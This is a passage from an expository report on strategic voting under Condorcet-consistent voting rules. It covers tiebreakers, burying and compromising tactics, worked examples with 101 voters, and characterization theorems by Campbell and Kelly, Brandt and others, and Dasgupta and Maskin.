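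The count of 24 does not extend in this way. Suppose nine voters split evenly among the three ballots in the cycle. Each majority is then six to three. One voter can reduce a majority to five to four but cannot reverse it, so under the fixed-default rule nobody can gain by lying alone at this profile.

With more than three candidates, the proof needs one more case than the textbook's three-candidate proof. Suppose the three original ballots rank the extra candidates below x, y and z, in the same order each time. If the tiebreaker elects x, y or z, the earlier argument applies. If it elects an outsider d, as the fixed-default rule does when d is the default, voter 2 can get z instead of d by ranking z first. Voter 1 can also gain by creating the cycle. Suppose voter 1's true ranking is d > x > z > y, followed by any remaining candidates, and the other two ballots are unchanged. Then z is the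 Condorcet winner, but if voter 1 reports the original ballot, with x > y > z > d, the cycle appears and d wins.

With an even number of voters, the direct proof fails because every nonzero margin is at least two. One voter can turn a majority into a tie but cannot reverse it, so she cannot create a Condorcet winner from a cycle by lying. Without a Condorcet winner, the definition of a Condorcet extension does not determine who wins. For even electorates of four or more voters, we therefore need the general theorem to show that someone can manipulate the rule.

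### Honest electorates with a Condorcet winner

When the number of voters is odd, no tiebreaker can confine manipulation to profiles where the voters' true preferences form a cycle. Campbell and Kelly (2003) prove in *Are serial Condorcet rules strategy-proof?* that with at least three candidates and an odd number of voters, three or more, every resolute Condorcet extension defined on all profiles has a profile with a Condorcet winner at which a single voter can gain by lying.

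The cycle-creating lies described above are enough to prove this. In each case, z is the Condorcet winner under the true profile, and one voter's false ballot makes a candidate she prefers win instead.

This proof uses the rule's winner at only one profile without a Condorcet winner, so the rule is manipulable even if it is undefined at every other such profile. Brandt and colleagues prove a more general result for an odd number of voters. They take the *Condorcet domain*, the set of profiles with a Condorcet winner, and add one profile in which three voters form a cycle and the remaining voters split evenly between two opposite rankings of the three candidates. On this larger set, every resolute rule that is onto and strategyproof is a dictatorship, whether or not it elects Condorcet winners.

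Botan and Endriss (2021), in *Preserving Condorcet Winners under Strategic Manipulation*, give an example with Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most pairwise contests. The true rankings of three voters over five candidates are as follows:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | c | a | e |
| 2nd | a | c | d |
| 3rd | b | e | b |
| 4th | d | d | a |
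| 5th | e | b | c |

Candidate a beats all four others, so a is the Condorcet winner. Voter 1 ranks c first, and c loses only to a. She cannot make c beat a, because she already ranks c first, but she can help other candidates beat a. If she moves b and d above a on her ballot, both of them beat a, leaving a with two wins. Candidate c still has three wins, more than anyone else, so Copeland's rule elects c.

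Botan and Endriss show that a similar lie works against every Condorcet extension that depends only on which candidate beats which, treats all candidates alike, and elects a single candidate at some profile without a Condorcet winner. Their proof starts with such a profile, where the rule elects x. Some candidate y beats x, and since y is not a Condorcet winner, some candidate beats y.

We can choose an even number of ballots that reproduce all these majorities, each with a margin of two, except that y now ties with every candidate who beat y. Add a voter whose true ranking is x first, y second and everyone else below. Her ballot breaks all of y's ties but cannot reverse a majority. If she votes honestly, y wins the tied contests and becomes the Condorcet winner. If she moves y to the bottom, y loses those contests, which restores the original majorities, and x wins.

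The proof does not assume that the rule treats all candidates alike, so it also covers the fixed-default rule and a fixed order on the Smith set, both of which depend only on the majorities and a choice made in advance. It does not cover Black's rule, because Borda scores depend on more than who beats whom, but the three-voter argument covers that rule.

Allowing some two-way ties does not avoid the problem either. Kelly and Campbell (1998), in *Incompatibility of strategy-proofness and the Condorcet principle*, prove that rules that may select one or two candidates cannot both be strategyproof and satisfy even a weak form of Condorcet's principle.

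### Why the number of voters must be odd

Campbell and Kelly restate their result on extensions in their paper on majority rule, where the main theorems assume an odd number of voters. The result on extensions also needs this assumption, because with an even number of voters, some tiebreakers ensure that no single voter can gain by misreporting preferences at any profile with a Condorcet winner.

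If there is no Condorcet winner, one such tiebreaker elects an undefeated candidate, meaning one who wins or ties every pairwise contest. If several candidates are undefeated, it chooses among them alphabetically, and if none are, it elects a default candidate.

Suppose c is the Condorcet winner and one voter lies. c's margins were all at least two, and one voter can lower a margin by at most two, so c is still undefeated. If the rule now elects another candidate w, then w is undefeated too, so c and w must tie. The liar has turned c's win over w into a tie, which she can do only if she truly ranks c above w, so she prefers the original result.

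The theorem still applies to this rule, so somebody can manipulate it at a profile without a Condorcet winner. Here is an example with four voters:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | c | b | a | c |
| Middle | b | a | c | b |
| Worst | a | c | b | a |

Candidate c beats b by three to one, b beats a by three to one, and a and c tie. Only c is undefeated, so c wins, although voter 2 ranks c last. If voter 2 reports a > b > c, then a ties with both b and c. Both a and c are now undefeated, and a, whom voter 2 prefers to c, wins the alphabetical tiebreak.

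## How voters exploit a fixed tiebreaker

The fixed-default rule is simple enough that one can work out, for each profile, which voters can gain by lying and how. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie, in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?*, call this rule "Condorcet-dean", where the dean is the default candidate. Here the default is d.

Suppose that w wins under honest voting and that a group of voters wants y to win instead. Every member prefers y to w, so their honest ballots already rank y above w, and changing them cannot give y more votes against w. So if w beats y on the honest ballots, w still beats y whatever the group reports.

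### Three kinds of profile

| True profile | Honest winner | Who can gain by lying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d is the Condorcet winner | d | nobody |
| another candidate w is the Condorcet winner | w | at most the minority who prefer d to w |
| there is no Condorcet winner | d | any majority who prefer some x to d |

When the default d is the Condorcet winner, no coalition of any size can gain by misreporting its preferences. The tiebreaker can only elect d, so a group that wants another candidate y needs y to beat every other candidate on the submitted ballots. But d still beats y however the group votes.

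*Another candidate w is the Condorcet winner.* The same reasoning rules out every replacement except d, who can win without beating anybody. The voters who prefer d to w are a minority, so they cannot make d beat w. To elect d, they have to stop w from beating some third candidate e without making anyone else the Condorcet winner.

Durand and colleagues describe a ballot that does this. Each member of the group ranks d first, e second, w third and the other candidates below. Then only voters who truly rank w above both d and e still report w above e. If they make up at most half of the electorate, w no longer beats e.

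This elects d as long as e does not beat d in the true profile. In that case e cannot beat d on the new ballots either, and every candidate other than e still loses to w. No candidate beats all the others, so the default, d, wins.

When there is no Condorcet winner and the number of voters is odd, some candidate x beats d. The majority who prefer x to d can all rank x first, which makes x the Condorcet winner. If the number is even, d may be undefeated. No coalition can gain then, because at most half of the voters prefer any given x to d, which is too few to make x beat d.

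### An example with 101 voters

Suppose the default is a, perhaps because a holds the office already, and the true preferences are as follows:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 40 | a > b > c |
| 35 | b > a > c |
| 26 | c > b > a |

Candidate b beats a by 61 to 40 and c by 75 to 26, so b wins if everyone votes honestly. The 40 voters who rank a first would prefer a to win.

Suppose 25 of them bury b by reporting a > c > b. Then c beats b 51 to 50, while a still beats c 75 to 26 and b still beats a 61 to 40. The three majorities form a cycle, and the tiebreaker elects a. Each burying voter reduces b's original 49-vote lead over c by two, so 25 is the smallest number that works.

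A larger number also works. If all 40 bury b, c beats b by 66 to 35 but still loses to a by 75 to 26, so c cannot become the Condorcet winner. If too few of them lie, b wins as before, so the 40 risk nothing as long as the other 61 voters are honest.

In a small committee, one voter may be enough to create a cycle. Accurate Democracy's *Voting Cycles* gives an example with seven voters and four proposals, in which C is the Condorcet winner until a voter called Uri moves C below D. Then D beats C, C beats B and B beats D, each by four votes to three. *Voting Cycles* calls this tactic "raising turkeys" and warns that it can backfire and enact the liars' least favourite option. It also claims that voters "cannot manipulate it to elect their preferred option", but this is true only until something settles the cycle. If Uri prefers B to C and the tiebreaker favours B, Uri gains by lying. If the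 tiebreaker favours D, Uri gets a worse result than C.

Accurate Democracy also lists ways by-laws may settle a cycle, such as a vote by the chair or tabling the motion. Tabling makes the status quo the default, so members who oppose every proposal have a reason to create cycles.

### How the other voters can reply

The 26 voters who rank c first rank a last, so burying hurts them most. They can keep it from working by compromising and reporting b > c > a. Then b is first on 61 of the 101 ballots and wins however the other 40 vote.

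Against 25 burying voters, only one of the 26 has to compromise to put b back ahead of c, by 51 to 50. Against all 40, 16 have to. The 26 lose nothing by compromising here, because c loses to both rivals by 75 to 26 and had no chance of winning. But everyone votes at the same time, so they have to anticipate the burying.

The 35 voters who rank b first have no such reply, because their honest ballots already help b as much as possible. They can only bury a in return. If 25 of them report b > c > a while 25 of the 40 report a > c > b, then c beats both a and b by 51 to 50 and wins, although 75 of the 101 voters honestly rank c last. The 35 might deter the 40 by threatening to bury a, but carrying out the threat would hurt the 35 too.

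No one can tell from the ballots whether anyone lied. If 25 voters truly rank a > c > b, the cycle is real and a is the honest winner. The 26 voters who then rank b first are manipulating the election, but they would cast the same ballots to defend it if the 25 had lied.

### When burying cannot work

There is a simple condition under which a Condorcet winner w is safe from the supporters of d:

> For every candidate e other than w, more than half of the voters rank w above both d and e. (When e is d, this just means above d.)

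Voters who prefer w to d have no reason to help d, so their ballots stay the same. Those who also rank w above e are a majority of the whole electorate, so w still beats e. This holds for every e, so w remains the Condorcet winner.

In the example, only 35 voters rank b above both a and c, and 51 are required. When 16 of the 26 voters move b to the top, the number of ballots ranking b above both rises to 51. Durand and colleagues call a candidate who meets the condition for every possible d a *resistant Condorcet winner*.

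The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the default in the example is c instead of a. The condition still fails, for the same reason as before, and the 26 voters who prefer c to b would like to create a cycle. If they bury b by reporting c > a > b, then a beats b by 66 to 35. Since a also beats c by 75 to 26, a becomes the Condorcet winner, and the 26 get their last choice. A cycle would require c to beat a, but these voters already rank a last, so they can't give c any more support against a. So nobody can gain when the default is c.

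### What a plain default costs

The fixed-default rule can elect a candidate whom every voter ranks last. But if nobody prefers the default d to any other candidate, nobody has a reason to create a cycle, so every profile with a Condorcet winner is safe from manipulation. Leaving the post vacant when there is no Condorcet winner might be such a default. If voters' true preferences form a cycle, any majority that agrees on a candidate can avoid the vacancy, but there are several such majorities, and they want different candidates.

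When some voters do like the default, lying can produce a result that is bad for everyone. Suppose 101 voters choose among four candidates and d is the default:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | w > x > e > d |
| 40 | x > d > w > e |
| 11 | e > w > x > d |

If everyone votes honestly, w wins, beating x and d by 61 to 40 and e by 90 to 11. But if the 40 voters in the middle row swap w and e at the bottom of their ballots, e beats w by 51 to 50. Since w still beats x and x still beats e, there is a cycle and d wins, which the 40 prefer to w. However, all 101 voters prefer x to d.

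Economists call such an outcome inefficient. Baharad and Neeman (2006), in *Robustness against inefficient manipulation*, classify voting rules, including several Condorcet rules, by whether coalitions can cause such outcomes.

### Comparing tiebreakers

A fixed order over the Smith set prevents this outcome, because d loses to all three of the others and is not in the Smith set. It also limits who can gain by burying. Suppose a group buries the Condorcet winner w to elect y. Since w still beats y, w is in the Smith set whenever y is, so the rule can elect y only if y comes before w in the order. Burying therefore cannot help any group replace a Condorcet winner who is first in the order with a candidate they prefer, but if the winner is last, supporters of any other candidate may be able to do so.

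A designated voter who picks her favourite from the Smith set works the same way as a fixed tiebreaker, with her ballot as the order. A group can therefore replace w with y only if she also prefers y to w, whether or not she takes part in the lie. If her favourite is the Condorcet winner, nobody can gain by lying. If the other voters don't know her ranking, burying w is risky because they can't be sure whom she will choose.

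Here is what each tiebreaker does in the 101-voter example after 25 of the 40 voters bury b:

| Tiebreaker | Winner |
| --- | --- |
| Default a, or a fixed order that starts with a | a |
| Default b, or a fixed order that starts with b | b |
| Default c, or a fixed order that starts with c | c |
| Designated voter | her favourite |
| Borda score (Black's rule) | a |
| Smallest worst defeat (minimax) | b |
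| Instant-runoff voting | b |

Burying b works under *Black's rule* too, because it also lowers b's Borda score. Honest ballots give b 136 points, a 115 and c 52. After 25 voters bury b, the scores are a 115, b 111 and c 77. The 35 voters who rank b first can respond under this rule. If five of them move a to last place, a drops to 110 points and b wins. But if all 40 bury b, b loses however many of the 35 do this, and c wins if at least 12 do.

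*Minimax* makes burying harder. In the cycle that 25 liars create, b still wins because its only defeat is by one vote, while a loses to b by 21 votes and c loses to a by 49. To elect a, the 40 voters must increase b's defeat to more than 21 votes, which requires 36 of them to lie. Durand's 2026 comparison of voting rules shows that minimax is safe from manipulation if, for every two other candidates d and e, the voters who rank the Condorcet winner w above both outnumber those who prefer d to w. Here the numbers are 35 and 40, so b narrowly fails this condition.

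With *instant-runoff voting* as the tiebreaker, the lie cannot elect a. Burying b does not change b's 35 first places, which are more than a third of the total, so b cannot come last in the first round. In the second round, b beats a. The 40 can make b lose only by getting c into that round and creating a majority for c over b, and then c wins.

Green-Armytage's *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections* explains why burying w usually helps only if w already has the fewest first-place votes among the candidates in the cycle. Voters who prefer another candidate to w already rank that candidate above w, so moving w further down does not affect w's first-place votes until their own candidate has dropped out.

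That can happen to a compromise candidate. In the example with Red, Purple and Blue, Purple is the Condorcet winner but has only 25% of the first places. If Red supporters making up just over 20% of the electorate rank Blue above Purple, Blue beats Purple, creating a cycle. Purple then drops out first, and Red beats Blue by 70% to 30%.

Green-Armytage simulated elections with 99 voters and four candidates placed at random on a two-dimensional map of political opinion. Voters casting identical false ballots could change the winner to one they preferred in about 10% of the elections under four rules that combine Condorcet's principle with instant-runoff voting, compared with 36% under minimax and 73% under the Borda count. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) tested 54 voting rules and found that, apart from dictatorships, instant-runoff voting and its Condorcet version were the most resistant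 to strategic voting.

With three candidates and three voters, the number of manipulable profiles is the same for every tiebreaker, but with five voters it varies. A coalition can then manipulate the fixed-default rule at 1,560 of the 7,776 profiles, or 20%. Durand (2015), in *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, found by computer that the minimum for a Condorcet rule is 720, or 9%. Only the rule that falls back on instant-runoff voting achieves this minimum. Rules that use only the pairwise vote totals, such as the fixed-default rule and Black's rule, cannot.

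### Asking voters for more than a ranking

The political scientist Richard Potthoff designed tiebreakers specifically to make burying useless. Potthoff (2014), in *Condorcet Completion Methods that Inhibit Manipulation through Exploiting Knowledge of Electorate Preferences*, first shows why no tiebreaker based only on rankings can do this. Suppose 100 voters submit these ballots:

| Number of voters | Ballot | Possible true ranking | Condorcet winner if this group lied |
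| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | X > Y > Z | X > Z > Y | Z |
| 33 | Y > Z > X | Y > X > Z | X |
| 31 | Z > X > Y | Z > Y > X | Y |

The ballots form a cycle, which could result from any one of the three groups burying the true Condorcet winner while the other two vote honestly. If the tiebreaker elects X, it rewards the first group in the case where that group lied. Likewise, electing Y rewards the second group, and electing Z rewards the third. The argument is the same as in the three-voter proof, except that each possible true profile here is single-peaked. Restricting voters' true preferences to single-peaked ones therefore does not prevent this manipulation if voters may still submit any ranking.

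Potthoff therefore asks voters for extra information. On one kind of ballot, each voter ranks the candidates and also gives the order in which she thinks the electorate as a whole ranks them. The second rankings matter only if the voters' own rankings produce no Condorcet winner.

With three candidates, one version of the rule counts every ballot as an approval of the voter's first choice. If she thinks the electorate's favourite is someone else, her ballot also counts as an approval of her second choice. The candidate with the most approvals wins.

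In the 101-voter example, suppose everyone knows that the electorate's order is b, a, c. The 35 voters who rank b first approve only b, and the 26 who rank c first approve c and b. Together they give b 61 approvals and a none. The 40 voters who rank a first approve a and whomever they put second, so a gets 40 approvals however they vote. They can create a cycle, but a cannot win it. If 38 or more of them bury b by ranking it below c, then c, their true last choice, gets the most approvals and wins.

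For more than three candidates, Potthoff applies this test to every group of three and combines the results into a full order. Potthoff proves that if there is a true Condorcet winner and everyone else votes as instructed, no group of voters with the same ranking can gain by voting differently. Another version, in which voters mark which candidates they approve, has the same guarantee. With three candidates, both versions also withstand coalitions of voters with different rankings.

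This does not contradict Gibbard's theorem, because following Potthoff's instructions is not a dominant action. It is best for a voter only if the others follow them too.

The voters also have to know which candidate is the Condorcet winner, and they can get this wrong in a close race. In Potthoff's example with 100 voters, B beats A by 51 to 49, but everyone believes that A leads by 51 to 49. The 40 voters who rank A > B > C bury B and create a cycle. The 45 voters who rank B > A > C think A is the electorate's favourite, so their ballots count as approvals of both A and B. Candidate A wins with 94 approvals to B's 51.

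A more cautious version counts a voter's second choice only if she thinks the electorate ranks her favourite last. In this example it elects B, by 51 approvals to 49. But with four or more candidates, its protection can fail if the candidates below the Condorcet winner form a cycle.

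## Where the Condorcet rule is safe from lying

Under a Condorcet extension, no coalition of any size can gain by lying if the true profile and the reported profile both have a Condorcet winner. In every successful lie so far, either the honest ballots or the false ones had no Condorcet winner.

Voters who prefer y to x cannot add to y's support against x by lying, so x still beats y. The same fact limited lies against the fixed-default rule.

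Campbell and Kelly call this the *folk theorem*. It holds for odd and even numbers of voters, and the members of the coalition need not have the same ranking. Only each voter's preference between x and y matters, so the theorem covers even voters with cyclic preferences. A coalition can still replace x with y if some member who prefers x to y reports the opposite, but that member is then worse off.

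By the folk theorem, the *Condorcet rule* is safe from lying. This rule elects the Condorcet winner and is defined only on the Condorcet domain, the profiles that have such a winner, so it needs no tiebreaker.

### Other rules on the same domain

Plurality, the Borda count and dictatorship are also defined on the Condorcet domain, since they name a winner at every profile. Excluding cycles does not make the Borda count strategyproof. Suppose three of five voters rank a > b > c and the other two rank b > c > a. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, but b wins the Borda count with seven points to a's six. If one of the three reports a > c > b, a and b tie at six points, and an alphabetical tiebreaker elects a, that voter's favorite. Both profiles are in the Condorcet domain, since a is the Condorcet winner before and after the lie.

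Campbell and Kelly's theorem of 2003 covers all such rules at once:

> If the number of voters is odd and at least three, and there are at least three candidates, then the Condorcet rule is the only rule on the Condorcet domain that is onto, strategyproof and not dictatorial.

With three voters and three candidates, the Condorcet domain has 204 profiles, so there are 3^204 resolute rules on it. Only four of them are onto and strategyproof: the three dictatorships and the Condorcet rule.

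The theorem also rules out majority voting within a committee. Suppose a rule for five voters elects the Condorcet winner among voters 1, 2 and 3 and ignores the other two. Nobody can manipulate this rule as long as the three have a Condorcet winner. But if their ballots form a cycle and voters 4 and 5 both rank x first, the rule picks no winner, even though x is the Condorcet winner of the whole electorate. However we choose winners for such profiles, the theorem implies that some voter can gain by lying.

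### The proof in three steps

Reny's proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem changes ballots one at a time. This can fail on the Condorcet domain, because an intermediate profile may contain a cycle that leaves the rule without a result. Campbell and Kelly choose their changes so that every intermediate profile has a Condorcet winner.

The proof first shows that x wins if every voter ranks x first. Since the rule is onto, x wins at some profile. If x is also the Condorcet winner there, the voters can switch one by one to ballots with x on top, and x remains the Condorcet winner. If the Condorcet winner is another candidate y, the voters switch one by one to ballots with x first and y second, starting with the minority who prefer x to y. Until more than half have switched, y still beats everyone. After that, x is first on most ballots. In both cases, the rule keeps electing x, because otherwise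 a voter who now ranks x first could go back to her old ballot and get x.

The longest step shows that x wins whenever more than half of the voters rank x first, unless the rule has a dictator. Suppose x loses at some such profile. Among these profiles, choose one where as many voters as possible rank x first, and let y be the winner. Every voter who doesn't rank x first must prefer y to x, since otherwise she could make x win by ranking x first. Campbell and Kelly show that y still wins if the majority move y to the bottom of their ballots. With the majority's ballots fixed this way, x is the Condorcet winner whatever the minority report, so the minority can submit any rankings without leaving the domain. Every candidate can still win, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem one member of the minority dictates the outcome while the majority's ballots stay fixed. A further argument shows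 that she is a dictator for the whole electorate.

This leaves Condorcet winners whom fewer than half of the voters rank first. Suppose x is one of them but y wins, and again choose a case where as many voters as possible rank x first. More than half of the voters prefer x to y, and at least one of them does not rank x first, because fewer than half do. If she moved x to the top of her ballot, x would win, so she could gain by lying. So y cannot win, and the rule always elects the Condorcet winner.

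The proof published in 2003 contained an error. Campbell and Kelly (2016) repaired it in *Correction to “A Strategy-proofness Characterization of Majority Rule”* without changing the theorem.

A companion theorem also rules out dictatorships by extending the domain to include voters with cyclic preferences. A dictator who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a would always prefer some other candidate to the winner, and could make that candidate win by reporting a ranking with that candidate on top. On this larger domain, the Condorcet rule is the only rule that is onto and strategyproof.

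### Even numbers of voters

Merrill (2011), in *Parity dependence of a majority rule characterization on the Condorcet domain*, showed that the 2003 theorem fails when the number of voters is even. In that case one voter cannot reverse a majority, so she cannot replace one Condorcet winner with another.

This allows absurd rules. For example, with three candidates and an even number of voters, a rule could elect b whenever a is the Condorcet winner, c whenever b is, and a whenever c is. No single voter can change the result without moving the profile out of the Condorcet domain, so the rule is strategyproof there. It is also onto and has no dictator, but it elects b even when every voter ranks a first.

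Campbell and Kelly proved that for even electorates, the Condorcet rule is the only onto and non-dictatorial rule on the Condorcet domain that neither a single voter nor a pair can manipulate. The condition on pairs excludes other rules because two voters acting together can change the Condorcet winner.

Fairness conditions also exclude them. In 2015 Campbell and Kelly proved that with at least three voters and four candidates, the Condorcet rule is the only strategyproof rule on the Condorcet domain that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. The absurd rule treats candidates differently, since it elects b when a is the Condorcet winner but c when b is. Their paper left open the case of three candidates and a number of voters divisible by four. Powers and Wells (2023), in *Another strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, proved that the result holds there too. Elkind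 and colleagues mention another version for an even number of voters, which replaces equal treatment of candidates with the requirement that a candidate cannot win if every voter prefers the same other candidate.

### A fixed order as an extra voter

When the number of voters is even, ties leave many profiles without a Condorcet winner. With four voters and three candidates, only 576 of the 1,296 possible profiles have one. If we fix an order of the candidates in advance and count it as a fifth ballot, the number rises to 1,206. The other 90 profiles, about 7%, contain a cycle once the extra ballot is counted.

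Brandt and colleagues call the profiles that have a Condorcet winner after this addition the *tie-breaking Condorcet domain*. On this domain, the rule that elects that winner is safe from lying by coalitions as well as by single voters. The folk theorem applies because the extra ballot works like the ballot of one more voter who is always truthful.

A fixed tiebreaker settles even splits between candidates without giving anyone a reason to lie, as long as no cycle appears.

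The extra ballot also restores the uniqueness result. Suppose the order is a, b, c and four voters split evenly between a and b as their first choice. The extra ballot makes a the winner, but if one of her supporters switches to b, b wins by three votes to two. Because one voter can now change the winner, the absurd rule above is no longer strategyproof. With an even number of voters, four or more, the only resolute, onto and strategyproof rules on this domain are dictatorships and the tie-breaking Condorcet rule.

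### Rules that use chance

Brandt and colleagues prove these results for a larger class of rules, which may elect candidates by lottery. Such a rule is strategyproof if honesty always gives a voter at least as high a chance as lying would of electing her favourite, of electing one of her top two, and so on down her ranking. Equivalently, no lie can raise her expected utility, whatever utilities she assigns to the candidates, as long as they agree with her ranking.

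Drawing one ballot at random and electing its top candidate is strategyproof in this sense, because your ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then you want your favourite on top. This is true even if some voters' ballots are more likely to be drawn than others. Such a rule is called a *random dictatorship*. In 1977 Gibbard proved that, with at least three candidates and no limit on the rankings, every strategyproof lottery rule under which each candidate is certain to win for some set of ballots is a random dictatorship.

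On the Condorcet domain with an odd number of voters, the strategyproof rules that meet the same condition are exactly the mixtures of a random dictatorship and the Condorcet rule. For example, a coin toss could decide whether to elect the Condorcet winner or the top choice on a randomly drawn ballot. In the election between Red, Purple and Blue, Purple would then win with probability 62.5%, Red with 22.5% and Blue with 15%. Purple would be certain to win only if the random ballot had no weight. With an even number of voters, the same result holds on the tie-breaking Condorcet domain, with the tie-breaking rule in place of the Condorcet rule.

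### How far the domain can grow

For an odd number of voters, adding a single cycle to the Condorcet domain can be enough to leave only dictatorships, as we saw earlier, even though most profiles outside the domain look harmless. Brandt and colleagues show more generally that on any connected domain that strictly contains the Condorcet domain, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules under which each candidate wins with certainty at some profile. A domain is connected if we can move between any two of its profiles by swapping neighbouring candidates on one ballot at a time, without leaving the domain. If a candidate has the same candidates above her on every ballot in both profiles, there must also be a route that never moves her.

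The earlier cycle with nine voters shows why this condition matters. Every majority in it was six to three, so no single voter could create a Condorcet winner. If we add only this profile to the Condorcet domain, the rule can elect any candidate there, and no single voter has a reason to lie.

A coalition does have a reason to lie, because whoever wins, six of the nine voters prefer the same other candidate and can make her the Condorcet winner by ranking her first. Brandt and colleagues show that with an odd number of voters, adding any profiles to the Condorcet domain leaves dictatorship as the only onto rule that coalitions cannot manipulate. This holds whether or not the larger domain is connected.

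With an even number of voters, the domain of all profiles with an undefeated candidate is also too large, because only random dictatorships are strategyproof there. In the four-voter example with the alphabetical tiebreaker, voter 2 gained by lying even though c was undefeated both before and after the lie.

### Rankings that never form a cycle

Campbell and Kelly point out that the Condorcet domain has a weakness, because a voter cannot tell whether her ballot is admissible without knowing the others. Any ranking is admissible if all the other voters have the same favourite, but almost any ranking could complete a cycle if they vote in a certain way. So an official could not enforce the restriction by checking ballots one at a time.

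The alternative is to limit the rankings that each voter can have, so that no combination of them produces a cycle. Economists also call such a set of rankings a "Condorcet domain", as Puppe and Slinko (2024) do in *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report*. In this report, the term always means the set of profiles that have a Condorcet winner. A set of rankings is *cycle-free* if no three of them order some three candidates as x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y.

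Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the Condorcet rule meets all of the following conditions if and only if the set of possible rankings is cycle-free:

- No coalition can gain by reporting other rankings from the set.
- A candidate does not win if every voter prefers the same other candidate.
- The rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.
- The winner still wins if some of the losing candidates withdraw.
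- Ties are negligibly rare. (The electorate is so large that the model treats it as a continuum.)

The folk theorem covers lying by coalitions. Plurality fails the condition about withdrawals, because Red wins a plurality vote against Purple and Blue but loses to Purple if Blue withdraws.

Dasgupta and Maskin give two examples of cycle-free sets. One is the set of single-peaked rankings. In the other, every group of three candidates includes someone whom no voter ranks between the other two. They suggest that Donald Trump was such a candidate in 2016.

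### Single-peaked preferences

Single-peaked preferences, which decrease on either side of a voter's favourite, are natural when the options are quantities. Elkind and colleagues give tax rates as an example. It would be strange for a politician whose favourite rate is 20% to prefer 70% to 40%.

Voters with single-peaked preferences never rank the middle one of three options last. A cycle requires each of the three options to be last on somebody's ballot, so these preferences cannot produce one. With an odd number of voters, the Condorcet winner is the median of the voters' favourites. Any option to the left of the median loses to it, because the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further right prefer the median. The same argument works for options to the right. Weymark (2011) credits the economist Duncan Black with showing this and with showing that the rule is strategyproof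 for odd electorates.

Dasgupta and Maskin apply this to a public good that everyone pays for equally. Each citizen names the amount she wants, and the median amount becomes policy. If five citizens want 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80 units, the result is 30. A citizen who lies either leaves the result unchanged or moves it further from the amount she wants.

When rankings are limited this much, other rules are also strategyproof, such as electing the leftmost favourite. Campbell and Kelly show that this rule fails on the full Condorcet domain. Suppose the order from left to right is x, y, z, two voters rank y first, and voter 3 ranks z > x > y. The rule elects y. If voter 3 reports x > y > z, it elects x, which she prefers. Her true ranking is not single-peaked because it puts the middle candidate last, but y is the Condorcet winner before and after the lie, so both profiles are in the Condorcet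 domain.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences that treat voters alike and never elect an option if everyone prefers another. With n voters, every such rule combines the voters' favourites with n − 1 fixed points on the line and elects the median. Elkind and colleagues describe these points as the votes of "phantom voters".

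An even electorate gets a fixed tiebreaker if one phantom is placed at a default option and the rest are split evenly between the far left and the far right. The extreme phantoms cancel out, so the rule elects the median of the real favourites and the default. The default wins if it lies between the two middle favourites, and otherwise the one closer to the default wins. For example, if four citizens want 10, 20, 60 and 80 units, a default of 30 gives 30, a default of 5 gives 20, and a default of 100 gives 60. The rule settles every tie, single-peaked preferences rule out cycles, and nobody can gain by lying.

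Other cycle-free sets allow strategyproof rules besides the Condorcet rule, and *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single Crossing Property* (2015) constructs a large family of these rules.

### Why majority rule and not another safe rule

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that any rule that meets all their other conditions on some set of rankings must be the Condorcet rule on that set. The rule that elects the leftmost favourite, for example, does not treat candidates alike, because between two candidates it elects the one on the left if even one voter prefers her.

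The proof starts with two candidates. Suppose y wins when 60% of voters prefer x. Since the rule treats voters alike and candidates alike, x must win when 60% prefer y. In that second case, a third of those who prefer y, 20% of the electorate, can report x > y. Now 60% of the ballots favour x, so y wins, as the voters who lied wanted. A strategyproof rule must therefore elect the majority's choice between two candidates.

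With more than two candidates, suppose y wins although a majority prefer x to y. If all the other candidates withdraw, y must still win, which contradicts the result for two candidates.

The 20% in this argument would have to coordinate. Dasgupta and Maskin show that the theorem still holds if the rule only has to withstand lies by arbitrarily small coalitions. Suppose x has 50.5% support against y. If y won, 1% of the voters would be enough for the lie above, so x must win. Now suppose x has 51.5%. If y won, 1% of the voters, all of whom prefer x, could report y > x, which would bring x down to 50.5% and make x win. So x must win at 51.5% too, and repeating this step extends the result to any majority.

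### Lies from outside the domain

These guarantees assume that false ballots stay within the domain. A voter who creates a cycle takes the profile out of the Condorcet domain, and the rule then needs another method for choosing a winner. For odd electorates, every such method gives some voter a reason to lie, as the proof for three voters showed.

Evidence that cycles are rare does not remove this problem, because voters can create a cycle by misreporting their preferences. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a study of American Psychological Association presidential elections that found "virtually no trace of a Condorcet paradox". In the earlier example with 101 voters, the true preferences contained no cycle either, but 25 voters created one by burying b.

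The preferences in that example are single-peaked, with b between a and c. The 25 liars reported a > c > b, which puts the middle candidate last. They could not submit this lie if the ballot asked only for a favourite. If the rule then elected the median favourite, b would win, with 40 voters naming a, 35 naming b and 26 naming c, and the 40 could do nothing to elect a.

For this to work, the organisers have to know the order of the candidates, and the voters' true preferences have to fit it. Dasgupta and Maskin find this plausible for public goods but less so for presidential elections. If the preferences do not fit the order, the median rule can be manipulated too. Suppose three voters' favourites are a, b and c, and the first voter truly ranks a > c > b. The median is b, her last choice. If she names c instead, c wins.

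Knowing that preferences are single-peaked along some unknown order is not enough to make the Condorcet rule safe from coalitions. Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011) prove in *Manipulation and Single‐Peakedness* that any procedure that is safe from coalitions under this condition must be dictatorial. Every ranking is single-peaked along some order, for instance the ranking itself read from left to right, so no ballot looks suspicious on its own.

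Dasgupta and Maskin use their lottery over the Smith set for elections in which voters can report any ranking. They prove that if the true rankings come from a cycle-free set, any coalition that tries to change the winner has at least one member who risks a worse result.

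## Random tiebreakers and ties left unbroken

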